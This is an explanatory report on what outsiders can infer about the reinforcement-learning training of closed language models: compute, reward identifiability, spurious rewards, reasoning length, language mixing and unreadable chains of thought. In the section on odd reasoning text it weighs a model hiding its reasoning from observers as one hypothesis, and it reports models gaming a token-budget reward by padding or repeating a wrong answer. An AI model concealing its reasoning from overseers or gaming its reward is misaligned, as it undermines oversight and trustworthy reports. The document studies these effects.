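| R1's RL took $6\times10^{23}$ FLOP | Erdil's reconstruction | Number of tokens and efficiency of the chips; DeepSeek's later figures point to less |
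| o1's RL was of a similar size to R1's | Similar benchmark scores | Similar model size, data and efficiency |
| Grok 4's RL compute equalled its pre-training compute | xAI's launch chart | The bars are to scale |

### Releases that may share a base model

Another way to judge the amount of RL is to compare releases with the same base model, since any improvement must come from later training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) makes a related argument about models with different bases. It holds that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, and that GPT-5 did better on many tasks because OpenAI focused on further training of a smaller model.

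Epoch AI's article illustrates this with \$200 million for pre-training GPT-4.5 and \$2 million for the training that followed. It suggests that new reasoning methods could have reached the same performance with \$20 million of pre-training. These figures are Epoch AI's, not OpenAI's. Epoch AI chose the \$200 million by analogy with the cost of Grok 4, and describes the tenfold saving as a rough estimate from limited data. It also notes that OpenAI could have distilled a larger model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run. Some of the apparent effect of RL would then come from imitating the larger model, and it would be unclear whether that model's compute should count.

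Outsiders often can't tell whether two releases share a base model. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implies that GPT-5 and its successors up to GPT-5.4 all built on older pre-training. But between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends, moved from September 2024 to August 2025, and the price rose from \$10 to \$14 per million output tokens. Both changes could mean a new base model, or an old one that OpenAI had trained further on recent text and sold at a higher price. The phrase "fully retrained" doesn't rule out the second explanation.

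GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 have the same training-data cutoff, so they are better candidates for a shared base model. If they share one, the improvement between them came from later training. That training could have been RL, SFT on better examples, or distillation from specialist models (as in DeepSeek-V4), so comparing the two still wouldn't show how much RL OpenAI had added.

Related models can also differ before RL begins. In the October 2024 talk, Hongyu Ren said that OpenAI gave reasoning data more weight in the pre-training of o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, and then put it through the same high-compute RL process as o1. o1-mini's strength in mathematics may therefore not come entirely from RL. Ren's remark is more useful than most public evidence because he named a specific choice at a specific stage of training.

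### The trade in training environments

Developers can also buy RL environments from specialist companies that build them. Kourabi and Patel (2026) cover this market and the buying habits of the large labs in *RL Environments and RL for Science*. They argue that the main capability gains of the preceding months came from using more compute for RL.

The supply of environments limits how fast that spending can grow. More chips don't help if the model has already mastered the available problems. Epoch AI says that a shortage of suitable problems could stop RL from scaling, and that the time it takes to build environments limits how quickly developers can expand it. A large order for new environments is therefore a sign that a developer plans to do more RL, and the subject of the tasks suggests which skills it wants to improve.

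A purchase is weaker evidence about any particular model. The buyer may replace the seller's grader, which changes the reward but not the tasks. It may keep some environments for testing or for a later release. It may also discard tasks that prove too easy or too hard, as HybridResearcher does during training. A contract for 1,000 spreadsheet tasks would suggest that the developer wanted its models to improve at spreadsheets, but a later model could have trained on all of them or none.

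## What outputs can and cannot reveal about a reward

Anyone with access to a closed model can collect as many of its outputs as they can pay for. Because RL makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, an investigator may be able to infer from these outputs what the developer rewarded. In one idealised case this inference is exact, but it requires the model as it was before RL and one setting from the training run. Developers of closed models rarely publish either.

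### The reward formula

The idealised case is RL with a KL penalty, continued until the model can't improve any further. For a question $q$, the developer maximises the average reward minus the penalty:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_o \pi(o\mid q)\Big[r(o)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(o\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o\mid q)}\Big]$$

To find the best possible model, take each output's probability under the reference model, multiply it by $e^{r(o)/\beta}$, and divide by the total, $Z(q)$, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

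$$\pi^*(o\mid q)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o\mid q)\,e^{r(o)/\beta}}{Z(q)}$$

Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(q)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Solving for the reward gives

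$$r(o)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(o\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o\mid q)}+\beta\log Z(q)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to the question, so it cancels when an investigator compares two answers.

Suppose the reference model gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1, and the trained model gives each with probability 0.5. The reward gap in favour of B is

$$r(B)-r(A)=\beta\Big[\log\frac{0.5}{0.1}-\log\frac{0.5}{0.9}\Big]=\beta\log 9\approx 2.2\,\beta$$

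An outsider sees only the even split between A and B. The table shows the reward gap that this split would imply under different assumptions.

| Reference model's probability of B | Gap if β = 0.1 | Gap if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.22 | +2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.22 | −2.2 |

The coefficient β affects only the size of the reward gap between A and B, but the reference model also affects its sign. Depending on the reference model, the same even split between A and B could come from a reward that favoured A, favoured B, or was equal for both.

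Someone who had the reference model but not β could still use the outputs to rank the answers to a question by reward. They could also tell that one gap in reward was twice as large as another, because β multiplies both. But they couldn't compare rewards across questions, because $Z(q)$ differs from one question to the next. For example, they couldn't tell whether a correct proof earned more than a helpful letter.

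### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula assumes that training reached the optimum. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic problems with β set to 0.05 and then to 0.1. If a correct answer earns 1 point more than a wrong one, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 485 million at β = 0.05 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. A problem that the model initially solved half the time would end up above 99.99% with either setting. The actual runs finished at 97% and 96%. They had evidently stopped short of the optimum, and their results were too close for anyone to work out β from them.

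Many developers of open models now drop the KL penalty, which sets β to zero. The optimal model then gives only the highest-scoring answers, so its outputs don't show how much lower the others would have scored. In practice, a model trained this way still resembles its starting point because training ends after a limited number of steps, but the formula no longer relates the model's change to the reward.

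DeepSeek kept the KL penalty for R1-Zero but replaced its reference model every 400 steps. If each of the 26 periods had reached its own optimum, the exponents would have added up, and the result would have looked like a single run with β 26 times smaller. GRPO also rescales the rewards, so the reward that drives the update differs from the one the developer wrote. Later training stages change the model further, and the final outputs don't show which stage caused which change.

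The formula applies to complete outputs, including the chain of thought, but users of a closed model may see only the final answer. If the reward depends only on the answer, the formula still holds for the answer's total probability, because the same factor multiplies the probability of every chain that leads to it. If the developer also penalised length or rewarded the language of the reasoning, two chains with the same answer could receive different rewards, and the answer's total probability would reflect a mixture of them.

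### What the theorems say

Inferring a reward from behaviour is known as inverse reinforcement learning. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied an easier version of the problem, in which the investigator knows what an optimal agent does in every situation. Many rewards still fit, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. For example, a constant reward fits any behaviour because it makes every action optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for picking the reward that most clearly separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives, but this may not be the reward the agent actually had.

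Cao and colleagues analysed agents that choose partly at random, which is closer to how language models behave. Their objective adds a bonus for varied choices in place of the KL penalty, but the two are equivalent once $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is included in the reward. They show that even perfect knowledge of the agent's probabilities leaves one number unknown for each situation. An investigator with 1,000 questions and four possible answers to each has 4,000 rewards to find but only 3,000 independent observations, because the four probabilities for each question must add up to 1. The missing 1,000 numbers are the $\beta\log Z(q)$ terms.

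The problem gets worse for agents that act over several steps. Adapted to the KL penalty, their theorem says that every reward consistent with the behaviour has the form

$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $a$ is the action, $T$ gives the probability of each next situation $s'$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The value of a situation, $v$, is the total reward an optimal agent expects from there on. Any choice of $v$ fits the behaviour equally well, so an investigator can't tell a reward for an action from a reward for what the action leads to.

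o1's outputs may not settle the dispute over whether OpenAI used process rewards, because some process rewards favour the same behaviour as an outcome reward. Suppose a grader estimates the probability of success after each step, and the reward for that step is the change in the estimate. In a correct solution, the estimate might go from 0.3 to 0.6, back to 0.4 and finally to 1. The rewards are +0.3, −0.2 and +0.6, for a total of 0.7. In a wrong solution, the estimate might go from 0.3 to 0.5 and then to 0, for a total of −0.3. The intermediate estimates cancel out, so the correct solution always receives exactly 1 more, as it would with an outcome reward of 1 or 0. The two schemes have the same optimum, so even complete knowledge of a fully trained model wouldn't distinguish them, though they could differ in how quickly the model learns. A fixed reward for every plausible-looking step would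 not cancel out, and it could change the final behaviour by encouraging extra steps.

According to Cao and colleagues, an investigator can recover a reward up to a single constant by observing optimal behaviour for that reward under two different discount factors, or in environments that work differently enough. The investigator must also know β and how the environments work. For a closed model, the developer would have to train two versions with the same reward in different environments and release both. Even that wouldn't help if the training task is a single question and answer, because there are no later situations to vary.

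Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed accepting this ambiguity if all the rewards that fit the evidence are equivalent for the investigator's purpose. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) goes further and measures the largest error that the investigator might make. In the example of answers A and B, suppose that the reference probabilities are known but β could be anything from 0.1 to 1. The reward gap then lies between 0.22 and 2.2, so the safest estimate is the midpoint, 1.21, which is off by at most 0.99. If the reference probability of B could also be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, the gap could be anywhere from −2.2 to +2.2. The safest estimate is then zero, and the investigator can't tell which answer the developer favoured.

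### Random rewards that raised scores

If coin tosses decided the reward, every answer would have the same expected reward, so the formula's optimum would be the reference model itself and training should change nothing.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO on a set of maths problems. They changed only the rule for giving a reward of 1 between runs. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

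| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Most of the gain from the useless rewards seems to come from a habit the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and made up the output. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time when it wrote code, and considerably less often when it reasoned only in words. Training with the coin-toss reward eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. To test this explanation, Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer with a sentence about using Python, and its score rose by 15 points.

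In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clip. Under a random reward, the advantages average zero, so the updates should cancel out. The clip prevents them from cancelling exactly, and the remainder favours text to which the model already assigned a high probability. Without the clip, runs of up to 650 steps didn't reproduce the steady gain, although some improved or got worse by chance.

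Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this area to leaked data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that useless rewards switch a model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. One result from Shao and colleagues fits this. On the AIME 2024 exam, the coin-toss reward raised the score by 10.2 points, against 15.3 for rewarding correct answers. On AIME 2025, whose questions are too recent for the model to have seen, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. But the model kept its accuracy on common test problems when researchers changed the numbers, which simple recall wouldn't explain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that random rewards mainly change how varied the outputs are, in experiments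 on training data that the researchers believe the model hadn't seen. Memorisation and the clip could both contribute.

The results depend heavily on the model. Useless rewards almost never helped Meta's Llama 3 models or the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models, and often made them worse. Even within the Qwen family, the same reward could have opposite effects on how often a model used code. Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose relative of the maths model, used code in 92.2% of its answers, but only 39.9% of those were correct, compared with 61.5% of its answers in words. Rewarding correct answers made this model use less code, and nearly all of its improvement came from questions on which it switched to words.

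An investigator who applied the formula to the coin-toss model would wrongly conclude that someone had rewarded Python or correct answers, even with both models available for comparison. An investigator has less evidence about a closed model. If it often reasons in code, the developer may have rewarded code, rewarded correct answers in a model that was already good with code, or rewarded nothing in particular.

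### Whether RL creates strategies or amplifies them

A finished model's strategies would mostly be evidence about its earlier training if RL only amplified what the base model could already do, but they would reveal more about the RL problems and rewards if RL created new strategies. The survey by Hu and colleagues described in the first section found studies supporting each view, and the two positions have since become clearer.

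Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for amplification in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. RL-trained models beat their base models with one attempt, but the base models did better with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

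A model given many attempts can guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems that each model had solved in an easier maths set. The base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. They also found that distillation, unlike RL, added new reasoning patterns. If they are right, an unfamiliar strategy in a closed model could be a sign of distillation from another model.

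The reward formula explains why the two positions are hard to separate. RL multiplies the probability of each output, so it can't produce one whose probability was exactly zero. But language models give almost every text some tiny probability, and the multiplier can be enormous. With β at 0.05 and a reward gap of 1, a one-in-a-million answer becomes nearly certain at the optimum. In practice, then, a "new" strategy is one that was too rare for anyone to find in the base model. Testing the base model many times wouldn't settle the matter, since an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,024 attempts.

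Controlled experiments avoid part of this problem by teaching a model known skills before RL. In a June 2026 arithmetic study, Krishnamurthy and colleagues replaced numbers with arbitrary symbols so that a small Qwen model couldn't rely on what it already knew. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The researchers used SFT to teach the model to work forwards, backwards or both ways, choosing at random, then used RL to reward correct answers on longer problems.

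The model that could use both methods improved from 47.0% to 95.7%, mostly by learning which method suited which problem. The model that could only work forwards went from 57.0% to 58.3%, because it was already nearly perfect on the problems that suited its method and never learned the other one. RL made existing skills more reliable only when the training problems were harder than those in SFT. In a related test, RL taught models to solve chains of three to five linked problems only if SFT had included chains of two.

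The experiment also shows that the choice of problems can affect a model's habits. When 50%, 75% or 90% of the RL problems suited forward reasoning, the trained model reasoned forwards in about the same proportion of its answers. The reward was the same in all three cases. An investigator who noticed that a model usually reasons forwards might wrongly conclude that the developer had rewarded it for doing so.

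A month later, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe reported the opposite result in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They trained a model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters using fixed rules, for example replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then used RL to reward it for reducing a long string to the right letter. On harder problems, the ordinary step-by-step solution didn't fit within the length limit, so the model needed a shortcut, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step.

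Before RL, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two highest difficulty levels, even with 1,024 attempts each. After RL, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts, although it hadn't trained on any that hard. The team could check every step against the rules, and most of the new shortcuts were valid combinations of steps the model already knew. The result also held for Qwen3-4B on a task about simplifying logic circuits. The trained model also used one valid shortcut that nobody had demonstrated and that the training problems didn't require.

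These findings conflict less than they seem to. Abdulsalam and colleagues count a compressed series of known steps as a new strategy, and their length limit strongly favored such compression. Krishnamurthy and colleagues were looking for a different method. In both studies, the outcome depended on what came before RL. The letter-rewriting model developed shortcuts only if its earlier training contained long runs of reductions. The same number of reductions shown one at a time wasn't enough. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a curriculum can also take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

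In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models of up to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used RL on puzzles. Their results suggest that a single RL run can both strengthen moves a model already prefers and promote moves it considered unlikely. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. A general increase in the model's confidence in its existing preferences explained these changes only moderately well.

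In ordinary maths training, much of what RL does is probably to amplify strategies the model already had, but the controlled studies suggest that it can also produce new ones. Without access to the model from before RL, an outsider can't tell whether RL amplified or created an unusual strategy in a closed model.

### How much a trait should change the estimate

An investigator can still learn something from traits that don't identify the training method on their own. The likelihood ratio, introduced in the previous section, gives the size of the update:

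$$\frac{P(X\mid \text{trait})}{P(Y\mid \text{trait})}=\frac{P(X)}{P(Y)}\times\frac{P(\text{trait}\mid X)}{P(\text{trait}\mid Y)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 6 of 10 models trained by method X have a certain trait, and 4 of 10 models trained by method Y have it. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the two methods seemed equally likely beforehand, finding the trait raises the probability of X from 50% to 60%, and not finding it lowers the probability to 40%. If X seemed only 10% likely beforehand, finding the trait raises its probability to about 14%.

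Weak evidence can add up. Five independent traits, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would give a combined ratio of about 7.6 and raise the probability of X from 50% to 88%. But traits of language models are often related. In the coin-toss experiment, accuracy and the use of Python rose together because much of the improvement came through Python. Someone who treated "better at maths" and "writes more code" as two pieces of evidence would count the same change twice.

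The correct ratio for a second trait uses only the models that have the first. Suppose the second trait also appears in 6 of 10 X models and 4 of 10 Y models, and both traits appear together in 5 X models and 3 Y models. Multiplying the separate ratios gives 2.25, or a 69% probability of X. Correctly comparing 5 in 10 with 3 in 10 gives a ratio of 1.67, or a 62.5% probability. If the two traits always occurred together, the second would leave the probability at 60%.

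The models used for comparison may be related too. Shao and colleagues found that models from the same family usually respond to a reward in similar ways, so ten Qwen models count as far fewer than ten independent cases. If most of the X models in a sample came from Qwen and most of the Y models from Llama, a difference between the groups might reflect the families rather than the training method. Comparing models that share a base avoids this problem, but the result may not apply to a closed model with a different base.

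A rare trait can still be useful evidence of how a model was trained. If it appeared in 1 in 10 models trained by X and only 1 in 1,000 trained by Y, finding it would raise the probability of X from 50% to 99%. Its absence would lower the probability only to about 47%.

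## Reading the length and wording of the reasoning

A chain of thought can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so it has many more traits to compare than a short answer. RL also acts on it directly, because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, in both the reasoning and the answer. But developers usually hide the reasoning of closed models, as the programmer Armin Ronacher notes, while outsiders can read that of open-weight models. For a closed model, an investigator may have only a summary, a few published excerpts or the number of tokens on the bill.

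| What the outsider has | What it can show | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Full chains of thought | How often particular words, languages and constructions occur | Which stage of training produced them |
| Summaries | The main steps, in rough order | The original wording, since a summary has its own style |
| Published excerpts | That a certain kind of text occurs | How often it occurs, unless the publisher gives counts or a random sample |
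| Token counts | Length, including the difference between right and wrong answers | What the tokens were used for |

The best-known excerpts come from OpenAI's o3, whose reasoning contains words such as "overshadow" and "marinade" where they make no apparent sense. The blogger 1a3orn, who wrote a post about odd reasoning text called *The unintelligibility is ours*, guessed in the comments that the public was seeing only the strangest 1 in 1,000 passages. A reader pointed to published counts in which "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in o3's reasoning on a set of science questions as in ordinary web text. 1a3orn conceded that the odd words were common, but still thought the passages researchers chose to show were unrepresentative.

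### Why wrong answers may be longer

R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that some of the growth may come from the way GRPO averages over tokens.

Suppose one of four rollouts is correct, which gives the same advantages as two in eight: +1.73 for a correct rollout and −0.58 for a wrong one. With GRPO's division by length in tokens, $|o_i|$, and leaving out the clip, rollout $i$ changes the weights in proportion to

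$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)$$

The policy-gradient theorem contains no such division. Its effect on each token is as follows:

| Rollout | Advantage | Per token, if 100 tokens long | Per token, if 1,000 tokens long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.0058 | −0.00058 |
| Correct | +1.73 | +0.0173 | +0.00173 |

Training penalizes long wrong answers less strongly, so the wrong answers that remain tend to be long. It reinforces short correct answers more strongly, which favours brevity among correct answers. If this bias were the main cause of the growth in length, wrong answers should get longer while correct ones stay short. If the model were learning to use more steps, correct answers should get longer too.

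When Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by the standard deviation, wrong answers did not keep getting longer. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports a related result from a simpler method, repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own responses. The model wrote longer outputs when trained on both correct and incorrect responses than when trained only on correct ones.

The bias's practical effect is less clear. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as minor in GRPO, because correct and incorrect rollouts contribute about equally to a single update. It reports a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that applies the clip to whole responses. *R$^2$PO* (2026) reports average lengths on 100 school maths problems. Correct answers averaged 212 tokens and wrong ones 281 at a reference point, apparently an early stage of GRPO training. After GRPO, the averages were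 212 and 295. Most of the gap already existed at the reference point, and with so few problems the small increase could be due to chance.

An outsider can measure this gap in a closed model from token counts and final answers alone, but it has several other possible causes. Hard problems need more steps and also produce more errors, so wrong answers would be longer on average even without bias in training. Sampling the same question many times and comparing the right and wrong answers removes most of this effect. The difficulty of the training problems also matters. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025), a harder training set produces more wrong rollouts, which strengthens the pressure towards length until the model can solve most of the questions.

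Developers can also reward length directly. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes experiments that gave small models a higher reward for finishing close to a token budget. With a budget of 500 tokens, a model sometimes padded its response by inventing a second problem. After long training with a budget of 50, the model mostly stopped doing useful calculations and adjusted its text to reach exactly 50 tokens. In one example, it stated a wrong answer of 14 metres several times without showing any working.

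A model can also learn to write at length by imitation. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen models on R1's output but did not train them with RL, so any long chains of reasoning they write come from their base model or from R1's examples. If R1's solutions were longer for harder problems, the Qwen models could learn that pattern too.

Even if an investigator could rule out all of these causes, the gap would be only weak evidence about whether the developer used GRPO. Liu and colleagues examined several popular open-source implementations of PPO and found the same division by length in all of them, although the PPO formula doesn't include it. A developer could also have used GRPO without dividing by length.

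### Mixed languages

Some wording that looks like a product of RL already appears in the base model's responses. Lambert initially took o1's "Wait, is that right" as a hint that something was grading its steps. Liu and colleagues gave 500 maths questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's base model, and found that it already wrote "wait", "Aha" and remarks about checking its work. R1-Zero did so more often, but responses with such remarks were not necessarily more accurate.

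Language mixing is more informative because developers have written rewards to discourage it. DeepSeek used one for R1, and it slightly lowered the model's performance. These rewards don't always eliminate the mixing. DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with RL using a language-consistency reward and a length penalty, but *The unintelligibility is ours* still found occasional Chinese words in its English reasoning, such as the word for "at least". So mixed languages in a closed model's reasoning don't show that the developer left out such a reward.

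In one of these Chinese phrases, which means roughly "also don't know", V3.2 wrote a wrong final character that sounds like the right one. People who type Chinese by sound on a Latin keyboard easily make this error. Since the model doesn't type, it probably learned the error from human text, which suggests that at least some of the mixing imitates the notes of bilingual people.

Language mixing can change sharply between releases from the same company. Readers of *The unintelligibility is ours* quote a count from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, made by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Characters from non-Latin scripts made up 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5, a 34-fold increase. The foreign words often made sense in context, and they were more common when the reasoning fell into repetitive loops. The increase suggests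 that OpenAI changed something in training, but the change could have been in the SFT data, the reward, the amount of RL or the base model.

### Clipped grammar and compression

Reasoning models often drop articles and verbs, which looks like a response to a length penalty. If the penalty is the cause, the shorthand should use fewer tokens than ordinary writing, and each token should carry more information.

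1a3orn's *The unintelligibility is ours* counts tokens in DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning on puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As the chain went on, the sentences got shorter and less grammatical, with fewer forms of "to be" and fewer spaces after punctuation. The model also abbreviated the animals' names, but this didn't save tokens in the examples given. "Dg" is two tokens where "Dog" is one, and "Ct" is one token, the same as "Cat". A passage with abbreviations took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words were written out.

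The abbreviations therefore saved no tokens in that passage, and 1a3orn concludes that the model was imitating the way people write notes. The test is weaker evidence about dropped words, which usually do save tokens. A length penalty could have made note-like writing more common even if the model learned the style from people and parts of the style waste tokens.

An informal experiment posted online tested the amount of information per token. It measured the entropy of the words in a chain of thought:

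$$H=-\sum_w p_w\log_2 p_w$$

Here $p_w$ is the share of all tokens in the text that are token $w$. Entropy is high when a text uses many different tokens about equally often. The chains of thought of a Qwen3-4B model trained with RL had about 0.7 bits less entropy than those of an instruction-tuned version told to think before answering. This drop is equivalent to using about 38% fewer different, equally common tokens, whereas compression predicts a rise in entropy.

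The experiment's author did not consider this strong evidence. Ordinary answers contain varied adjectives and other decoration, so entropy might first fall as RL removes these and rise later as the model compresses what remains. The formula also ignores word order. Testing a model at many points during one RL run would help, but the author found no suitable public checkpoints.

The token-budget experiments in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* also failed to produce compressed reasoning that was useful but unreadable. In one run, the budget shrank gradually until the model used about 180 tokens per response. Its accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, but the text generally remained readable. Small models may be unable to compress their reasoning, so a much larger model could respond differently.

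### Explanations for odd words and nonsense

The strangest passages in o3's reasoning repeat words such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "illusions" many times, sometimes without forming a recognisable sentence. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes, which can occur together. The researcher Jozdien studied similar text in other models and also considered unstable training as a possible cause. The table lists compression separately from the more general idea of a useful private vocabulary.

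| Explanation | How the odd text would arise | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Useful private vocabulary | Words take on new meanings that help the model solve problems | Removing the words greatly reduces accuracy, and their frequencies follow the same statistical pattern as in human languages |
| Compression | A length penalty favours shorter ways of writing | The text uses fewer tokens for the same content |
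| Leftover text | Useless words happened to appear in rollouts that earned a reward | Removing them has little or no effect |
| Context refresh | Filler separates the model from a failed line of thought | The odd text comes in large blocks, removing it does some harm, and models with tools need it less |
| Concealment | The model hides its reasoning from people | The odd text is more common when people are likely to be reading |
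| Natural drift | Nothing in training keeps the language stable | Requiring ordinary language costs no accuracy |
| Conflicting habits | Two learned procedures interfere with each other | The odd text appears on unusual combinations of topics and doesn't increase much during training |
| Unstable training | Updates damage the model's language | The text is useless, and a more stable training run avoids it |

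Outcome rewards naturally produce leftover text. If a correct rollout in the earlier example contains the word "marinade", that word gets the same +1.73 advantage as the useful steps. Over many rollouts, a useless word should appear about as often in failures as in successes, so its positive and negative advantages should cancel out. They won't cancel if the word tends to follow good reasoning, or if a few lucky rollouts make it common early on.

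There is some evidence against concealment. 1a3orn reports that "marinade" was 8,344 times as common in o3's reasoning on science problems as in human text, and 6,943 times as common in its reasoning on alignment tests. If o3 used the word to conceal its reasoning, it should be more common in the alignment tests, where a model might expect people to be checking.

DeepSeek's language reward lowered performance, which is evidence against pure drift, because under pure drift the reward would have had no effect on performance. But the drop doesn't show that R1-Zero had invented a better language. The reward discourages any text outside the target language, so it could also remove useful habits that the model had learned from bilingual people.

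The explanations may also apply at different times. 1a3orn suggests that a word could start as leftover text, survive because it helps the model escape a repetitive line of thought, and later become part of its reasoning. A commenter on *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* expects experiments to give contradictory results for this reason, with some models ignoring their gibberish and others relying on it.

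### Producing nonsense on purpose

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* shows which training settings can produce nonsense. The team used GRPO to train two Qwen models distilled from R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on maths. Each step usually had 128 questions, with five rollouts per question. Another language model then rated how readable the responses were.

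The most effective setting was the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature $T$, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one token is 900 times as likely as another at $T=1$, it is only about 93 times as likely at $T=1.5$, so rare tokens appear much more often.

| Setting | Effect on the text | Effect on the task |
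|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.5, with a bonus for varied text | Random foreign words and bits of code between readable steps | Accuracy stayed stable or rose in several runs |
| Temperature 1.3, or no bonus for varied text | Little or no odd text on the same school maths problems | The model could still learn the task |
| Temperature 1.5 without the bonus, on about 64,000 more varied problems | Some nonsense, even when the finished model ran at temperature 1 | The model often still answered correctly |
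| Negative KL coefficient, which rewards drifting away from the reference model | Readable reasoning followed by long strings of repeated symbols | Accuracy often stayed high |

In almost every example, the steps needed to reach the answer remained readable, and the model seemed to have learned to ignore the nonsense around them. This fits leftover text or unstable training better than a private vocabulary. But the experiments were unrealistic. Developers don't normally reward drift, and the high temperature damaged the final answers as well as the reasoning, whereas o3's answers were readable.

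Some odd tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in several runs with different random seeds. Two models with the same base can therefore develop the same odd tokens independently, so shared odd tokens don't prove that one model trained on the other's output.

### A study of 14 models and its failed replication

Jozdien's 2025 study looked for unreadable reasoning in models that outsiders can inspect. It gave 14 models questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and used GPT-4o to grade the text, with higher scores for less readable text. Ten of the 14 were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, a large Qwen3 model and six versions of Claude. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1.

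Every reasoning model Jozdien tested, except the Claude models, sometimes produced unreadable text before a readable answer. DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1, almost never did. Jozdien concluded that RL probably caused the difference.

The result for R1 did not replicate. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), ran the same code on 100 questions with three answers each, but used a different company to host the model. The average score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no answer scored above 5. The model also got 29% of its answers wrong, compared with 40% in the original data. On the questions that had produced the least readable reasoning, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. The original host had probably set up the model incorrectly. Jozdien accepted that this had contaminated the results and that some of the study's conclusions lacked good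 evidence.

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* also failed to reproduce the garbled text from R1, although it did reproduce the result for QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen family. It found that different grader models disagreed about the same text, and that GPT-4o tended to give worse scores to reasoning that contained Chinese, even though the Chinese usually made sense. Reasoning with frequent changes of mind also tended to score worse. A poor readability score could therefore reflect language mixing or self-correction, which have different causes.

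Jozdien also tested whether QwQ needed its unreadable text by cutting each chain at the point where it became hard to read and making the model answer from what was left. Wrong answers rose by 36%. This increase doesn't show that the unreadable text was useful, because the cut also removed any readable steps that came later. A fairer test would remove only the unreadable text, though the edited chain may be unlike anything the model saw in training.

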